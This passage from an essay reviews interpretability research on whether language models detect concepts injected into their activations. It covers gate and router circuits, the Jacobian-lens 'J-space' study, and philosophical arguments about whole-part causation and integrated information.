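Pairs about computer code alone gave a score of 8.3, and multilingual pairs alone gave 14.9, although neither set concerned introspection. The ability therefore seems to be a side effect of learning to choose between answers.

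The grading method may help explain the negative scores. The grader counted incoherent answers as no, so if a model usually answers yes and an injection garbles some of its answers, its rate of yes answers falls on trials with an injection, when it should rise.

Preference training might build a detector for injected concepts, or it might reveal an existing sensitivity by teaching a model that reports detections too readily to say no by default. There is some evidence for both. Macar and colleagues found that the components they think are responsible for detection behaved quite differently before post-training, which suggests that post-training develops them. But removing one direction in Gemma's activations, linked to refusing harmful requests, raised detection at a moderate injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one fixed, trained vector to the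 model's activations raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. A single vector can't supply much of a detection mechanism, so the finished model must already have had most of it.

Preference training alone is probably not enough to produce self-monitoring either. When Macar and colleagues applied it to Gemma before any other post-training, their best score was 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the finished model. With OLMo, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the effect.

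### Teaching models to report injections

Developers can also train the ability directly. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether a concept had been injected and to name it. Some training examples had no injection, some had random noise in place of a concept, and some had a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

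| Model | Parameters | Detection before training | Detection after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 7.9% | 95.5% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 5.8% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 8.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 1.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek | 7 billion | 0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0% | 90.8% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm on trials without an injection. Before training, the larger Llama did worse than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen did better than the smaller one. After training, the larger model did better in both families. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen nearly matched a Llama ten times its size, so size explains only part of the variation.

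The sentence task gives a more extreme result. The one-billion-parameter Llama began at chance and reached 60.6% after about 2,000 examples, well ahead of the two larger models. This lead may reflect which layers received injections during training, so it does not show that small models learn introspection better. The paper's appendix lists only layers 0 to 15 for training, while the test covered layers throughout each model. If that list applied to every model, training covered all the layers of the smallest model but only half of the 32 layers in the largest.

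The paper also says that training carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, because the smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance is 50%, so on average the model still could not do the task, although it reached 100% at the best layer and strength.

The trained models in *Steering Awareness* learned a fairly narrow skill. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of vectors calculated by other methods when those vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors. It detected at most 9% of those that pointed in other directions. It also ignored 94% of random vectors, but its training had included random vectors, so it may have learned to ignore them.

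The ability also didn't help the models resist the injections, so in Nelson and Narens's terms they had monitoring without control. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after training, and in Gemma the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because untrained models often produce gibberish under a strong injection, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer.

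The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the changes to its weights by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection. After the training, the larger Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests even without an injection, up from 1%.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B comes to answer yes after an injection. They used a transcoder, which is trained separately to approximate a block of ordinary units and breaks the block's activity into many features. Each feature responds to a pattern, such as geological vocabulary.

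Some features, which the researchers call gates, push the model towards answering no and are most active when there is no injection. Others, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. The model answers yes when this suppression weakens its default no enough.

A small calculation shows why detecting an injection in either direction takes two steps. Let x be the strength of an injection along some direction, negative for the opposite direction. One carrier outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. A gate outputs 4 minus their sum, so it is at 4 without an injection and falls to 1 when x is 3 or −3. A single unit that takes only x as input can't do this, because its output either rises or falls as x increases.

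The real gates behave this way, and experiments show that they affect the answer. When the researchers reset the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "no" to their no-injection values during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave these features their injected values without an injection, the model reported one on up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" made no real difference.

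When the researchers made the model begin its answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, it still named the concept on 46.2% of trials with the gates reset, compared with 57.7% before the reset. Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept therefore depend on partly different processes, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect an injection without identifying its content.

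The carriers are much harder to isolate, since there are hundreds of thousands of them and resetting the strongest ones reduced detection only modestly. For several concepts, resetting all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. Each carrier seems to contribute a little evidence, which the gates combine.

### Thirty-two heads and a router

Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder's features may not match what the model computes, so they looked for attention heads instead. They used their ten-token task, in which the model names the altered token or answers "none".

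They ran the same prompt with and without an injection and copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. They used a search procedure to choose 32 heads in the middle layers whose outputs had the largest combined effect on whether the model named a token at all. These gate heads make up 2.8% to 4.2% of each model's heads. In a later layer, one or two router heads had the largest effect on which token the model named.

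| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Injection: share of "none" answers** | | | |
| No patching | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Gate heads from a run without injection | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| **No injection: share of answers naming a token** | | | |
| No patching | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Gate heads from a run with injection | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Router heads only, from a run with injection | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |

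Copying the gate heads' outputs alone makes models report injections that never happened and miss many that did. Copying the router heads' outputs alone has little effect. Another test combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one token with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' token on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token on 3% to 5%.

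The researchers also forced the router heads to attend to the wrong place. Qwen then named the wrong token on 63% of trials and Llama on 70%, and each named the right one on less than 4%. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the wrong token on 36% of trials and the right one on 28%.

Patching any set of 32 heads might disturb a model, so Zou and colleagues also patched random sets from the same layers, which had smaller effects. They searched separately for heads that turn reports on and heads that turn them off, and the two sets shared 16 to 18 heads. Random sets from the same layers would have shared about five in Qwen and eight in the other two models. The heads are therefore not arbitrary, but they are not a uniquely defined part of the model. The searches used only one way of labelling the tokens, but the effects carried over to five others.

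Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered for detection, and that removing whole attention layers barely affected it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that their trained Gemma did not depend on any small group of heads either. In that model, vectors for different concepts gradually turn towards a shared direction as they pass through the later layers, and the final direction determines the report.

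The difference between the tasks may explain much of this. Zou and colleagues alter one earlier token, so attention has to carry the information to the place where the model answers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa usually inject at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, so the information has much less distance to cover. The models and their training also differ, so there may be more than one way for a network to detect an injection.

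### What a small circuit reads

The experiment shows that the outputs of 32 heads can control a report, but not that these heads could compute those outputs alone. In Llama, the injection enters at the lowest layer, while the gate heads are 13 to 16 layers higher. The router heads attend to the token after the altered one, so earlier layers must already have passed the information along. The patched outputs also came from a complete run of the model with an injection. Similarly, one neuron carries the cricket's corollary discharge, but many others produce the rhythm of the song.

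Zou and colleagues also asked why models locate some concepts better than others. The concepts that models located well changed the information available to the gate heads only 8% to 22% more than the others did, on the main measure. But the heads' queries, which determine what the heads respond to, matched those changes 20% to 80% more strongly. Whether a model reports a change therefore depends on how well the queries match it as well as on how large it is. Since the heads and the signals they read develop together in training, it makes little sense to attribute the ability to the heads alone.

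The evidence that training produces self-monitoring is stronger than the evidence that size does. OLMo gained the ability during training while its parameter count stayed the same, and a one-billion-parameter model learned from about 2,000 examples to locate injections. Size probably helps too, since larger models in the same family usually did better. This might be because larger networks are more likely to form useful connections during ordinary training, but no experiment has tested this for introspection.

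The comparisons also include only one finished model of each size from each family. If introspection depends on chance as other abilities do, the failure of the untrained one-billion-parameter Llama may be weak evidence about small models in general. Researchers could train ten one-billion-parameter models and ten three-billion-parameter models, using different starting weights but the same data and post-training, and count how many can locate an injection. If even one of the smaller models could, three billion parameters would not be a minimum.

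## Whole-part causation in artificial neural networks

Copying the outputs of 32 attention heads from one run of a language model into another can make the model report an injection that never happened. A few lines of code can also replace many active units while keeping their collective state the same, which would be very difficult in living tissue. People who disagree about whole-part causation can therefore agree on every measurement in an experiment, so their remaining disagreement can't be due to missing data.

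### Directions across many units

Language models store many concepts as directions across thousands of units, such as Lindsey's vector for "bread". In a layer with only four units, a concept might correspond to the direction (½, ½, −½, −½). Multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the products measures how strongly the concept is present. If the activations are (3, 1, 2, 4), the result is −1. Moving the activations by 2 along the direction changes them to (4, 2, 1, 3) and raises the result to 1.

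The reading changed by 2, while each unit changed by only 1. The difference is much larger with more units. In a layer of 10,000 units, a direction of length 1 can have a component of 0.01 or −0.01 for every unit. Moving the activations by 5 along this direction changes the reading by 5 but each unit by only 0.05. If the activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the reading changes by five times its usual variation, and each unit changes by a twentieth of its own. A later unit whose weights match the direction would respond strongly, although the change would be hard to notice in any single unit of the first layer.

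The activations can also change a lot without changing the reading. In the four-unit layer, adding 10 to the first activation and subtracting 10 from the second gives (13, −9, 2, 4), and the reading is still −1. A later unit that responds only to this direction gets the same input as before.

An interventionist such as Woodward can call the reading a cause, because changing it changes the later unit. The reading also meets List and Menzies's difference-making test better than the exact activations do, much as Kuramoto's average arrow met it better than the positions of the other three oscillators did.

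A reductionist replies that the experimenter changed only the units. "Move by 2 along the direction" and "add (1, 1, −1, −1) to the activations" describe the same operation. The later unit responds because its weights multiply the individual activations, and there is no further step in which the direction acts. Kim could accept that the reading is a cause, since it reduces to the activations, but he would say it has no causal powers beyond theirs. He seems to be right about that. Even so, the interventionist's description is more useful because it also covers other changes to the activations that would have had the same effect.

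In a simple layered network, neither description involves a whole acting on its own parts, because the direction is in one layer and the units it affects are in the next. In a transformer, each token has one vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in turn. A direction in this vector can therefore affect the numbers that make up the same vector one layer later. This is whole-part causation with a delay, a form of causation that Kim considered harmless.

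### Testing a higher-level description

A direction in a network's activation space may seem to represent something without the network using it that way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a mathematical theory of when a simple causal description is faithful to a complicated system. The main test is an interchange intervention, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the description is faithful, making the matching swap in it should predict the network's new output.

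For example, a network might add three numbers, X, Y and Z. The proposed description is that it first adds X and Y, then adds Z to the result. The network's middle layer has two units, with activations X + Y + 2Z and X + Y − 2Z. The output is three-quarters of the first plus a quarter of the second, which always equals X + Y + Z.

The average of the two units equals X + Y, though neither unit does on its own. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units are at 9 and −3, their average is 3, and the output is 6. With the inputs 7, 2 and 2, the units are at 13 and 5, and their average is 9. If the average in the first run is changed from 3 to 9, then according to the description, the output should be 9 + 3, or 12. Adding 6 to both units makes this change in the network without altering the difference between them.

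| Swapped in from the second run | Units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 and −3 | 6 |
| The average of the units | 15 and 3 | 12 |
| The first unit | 13 and −3 | 9 |
| The second unit | 9 and 5 | 8 |

Only swapping the average gives 12. A rival description, in which the network adds Y and Z first, predicts that swapping their sum would give 1 + 4, or 5. No swap in this layer could match that description's predictions across different inputs, because the layer carries X and Y only as a sum.

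One successful swap could be a coincidence, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a description is an exact abstraction of the network if every swap has the predicted result. For large language models, researchers usually aim for an approximate abstraction and report the share of swaps that succeed.

The test makes the claim that a network "adds the first two numbers first" precise and falsifiable. But it can't reveal a higher-level cause that the activations leave out, since a faithful description has to agree with what the activations do. The translation between the two levels also needs to be fairly simple, because an arbitrarily complicated one may itself do the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network.

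### Measures of emergence

Effective information, the measure behind Hoel's theory of causal emergence, treats all states as equally likely. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel made an early attempt to apply it to deep networks in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020). According to *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021), the method sets a layer's inputs at random and measures how much information the layer's output gives about them.

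For example, suppose a unit turns negative inputs into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. If its input is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4, the output gives 2 of a possible 3 bits of information about the input. Grouping the four negative inputs into one state and making the five resulting states equally likely raises this to 2.32 bits, which counts as causal emergence by Hoel's first version. The gain comes from changing the odds of the inputs, which Aaronson objected to. The input is now negative a fifth of the time instead of half. The 2021 paper also changed the odds, by drawing inputs from a bell curve on the grounds that this is closer to real data.

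Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, instead used a method related to that of Rosas and Mediano, who are both on the team. They recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every step while language models wrote 100-token answers. For each pair of heads, they then estimated the persistent synergy, which is information that the two heads carry only jointly, both at one step and at the next. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, synergy was most prominent in the middle layers, while heads in the early and late layers mostly carried redundant information. Pythia-1B, a smaller model, developed this pattern during training.

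The team also switched off heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads lowered scores the least. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated the redundant half or a random half. With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

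These experiments are good evidence that the selected heads matter, but weaker evidence that synergy is the reason. The random heads came from the whole model, whereas the synergistic ones were mostly in the middle, so the damage could come from disturbing the middle layers. Comparing synergistic heads with others from the same layers would help test this. The recordings also include only the length of each head's output vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so a head could switch from one concept to another without any change in the data.

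The results also do not show downward causation, even in the weak sense that Rosas and colleagues gave the term. In Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' terminology, this kind of downward causation would be joint information about two heads turning into information about one of them. They instead measured persistent synergy, which the two-bit system that preserves its parity also has.

### A workspace made of directions

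*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that directions have a causal role in language models. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. They calculated how a tiny change to the activations in each layer would change the model's scores for every token it might write, now or later, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. For example, if raising one activation by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03 in one prompt and by 0.01 in another, the slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. The average slopes for all the units in a layer form that layer's direction for "spider".

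A table of such slopes is called a Jacobian, so the team named its method the Jacobian lens. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to produce a word from what the activations do in one particular context. The J-space consists of combinations of a small number of these directions, usually up to 25 at a time, and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 similar questions, and they took effect earlier in the model than direct swaps of the answers did.

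The same swap can also affect many different tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the predicted answer first, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength, and the swaps worked especially poorly for numbers.

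Other tasks seem to bypass the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. In a similar test, changing the model's count of the characters affected its answer when they asked for the count, but it still broke lines of text at the right width.

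These results fit workspace theory, in which widely available information supports report and flexible reasoning, while routine processing does not depend on it. The team also found something like ignition when they gave the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

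One objection is that the method is bound to succeed, because it selects directions that strongly affect the output. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) make this point about the breadth of the directions' influence. The objection explains the spider result less easily, because the method selected the direction for making the model say "ant", but the swap made it say "6".

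Gurnee and colleagues also used a separate method to find how the model represents an unspoken intermediate step. They split that representation into a J-space component and the rest. The J-space component made up only 10% to 15% of its variance. They then swapped each part in 90 questions:

| Part swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-space component | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space component held fixed | 6% |

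The rest seems to have most of its effect by changing the J-space component in later layers. In the middle layers, the weights of the next block of ordinary units also amplified the J-space directions about ten times as much as random directions, but gave no such boost to the directions in which single units write their output. This is a good reason to treat the J-space directions as more than the researchers' way of describing the model.

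The study still gives little support to Sperry's view that the state of a whole network governs its units. The influential directions are spread across the layer's units, but they make up a small share of its activity. The study shows only that one component of the activity affects many later components. A reductionist can also point out that the amplification comes from weights between individual units.

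Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but are not yet convinced that these form a unified stream. Some might help with arithmetic and others with stories, through separate mechanisms. The evidence for the specialised modules of classic workspace theory is weaker still. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what brings a concept into the J-space, and their main method can identify only concepts that fit into one token. They can't make sense of some of its readings. Replications are at an early stage. In the invited commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example, both on open models.

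Some J-space contents look like self-monitoring. For example, "damn" appeared when the model failed to suppress a thought. The model had a J-space before post-training, but its contents didn't yet seem to reflect the assistant's point of view. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see preliminary signs of self-monitoring in these findings. But a word for failure could describe the situation without guiding what the model does next. When the researchers wrote an answer for the model that went against its preferences, "BUT" appeared in the J-space, yet the model did not argue for the option it preferred, which suggests at most monitoring without control.

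### Feedback through written words

In the brain, loops between areas keep information in the workspace. A transformer has no such loop within a forward pass, which Dehaene and Naccache regard as a key difference. They add that its many layers could partly replace a loop, because each layer can carry the processing a step further. Gurnee and colleagues make the same argument and note that the number of layers limits how long this can continue. To go beyond that limit, the model has to produce output and read it back as input.

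Attention to earlier tokens doesn't remove this limit. In a model with 40 layers, the result of layer 30 at one token can reach layers 31 to 40 at the next token, but it can't reach layer 10. The token the model writes can reach layer 10, because it enters at the first layer, but it carries far less information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while an activation vector consists of thousands of numbers.

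The loop seems to help with reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, Claude did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer directly than if it could write out the steps. They think the written steps replace some of what Claude would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

Writing a token is also a clear case of a whole network later affecting its own parts. The network uses all its layers to choose the token, which then changes the activations of units from the first layer up. Kim would count this as another harmless case with a delay. But the units in the first layer receive only the token. Two very different network states that lead to the same token affect these units in the same way, and so does a person who types that token in. The token therefore makes the difference to these units, rather than the state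 of the whole network.

### The objection from integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with a kind of causal unity in a physical system. Its measure, Φ, is supposed to show how much causal structure a whole has that its parts lack. Roughly, one divides the system in two, blocks all influence from one part to the other, and calculates how much this changes what the system can cause. Φ is the smallest such change across all divisions and both directions.

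If unit A affects unit B but B doesn't affect A, blocking influence from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any network in which activity runs only one way, whatever its size or abilities. There is also a separate objection for digital computers, because integrated information theory applies to the physical components and not to the program. A conventional chip could simulate a brain full of feedback loops and still have a very low Φ, because its transistors are connected very differently from neurons. Feedback through written tokens is part of the program, so on this theory it doesn't make the chip an integrated whole.

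Functionalists, who define mental abilities by what a system does, reply that a one-way network can behave exactly like a loop. Suppose two units, A and B, each copy the other's last state. Starting from 1 and 0, they switch to 0 and 1, then back. A one-way network can produce the same sequence by using a new pair of units for each step. The loop has a positive Φ and the one-way version has a Φ of zero, but they behave the same for as many steps as there are pairs. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of successive steps may be what matters, and that the brain uses loops to get more of them. They concede that their experiments don't bear on theories that tie consciousness to physical causal structure.

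The functionalist reply works well for self-monitoring. The cricket's corollary discharge, for example, would work just as well if the auditory pathway sent nothing back to the circuit that drives the wings.

The two networks behave the same way, but the difference between them matters for whole-part causation. In the loop, the state of the pair at one moment determines what A and B do at the next, so a whole affects its own parts after a delay. In the one-way version, each pair affects only new units. A transformer writing text is harder to classify. Its program applies the same weights at every token, so one can say the same units are active again and the last written token has affected them. But the chip may do the arithmetic for one unit in different circuits each time, and then no single physical part corresponds to that unit from one token to the next.
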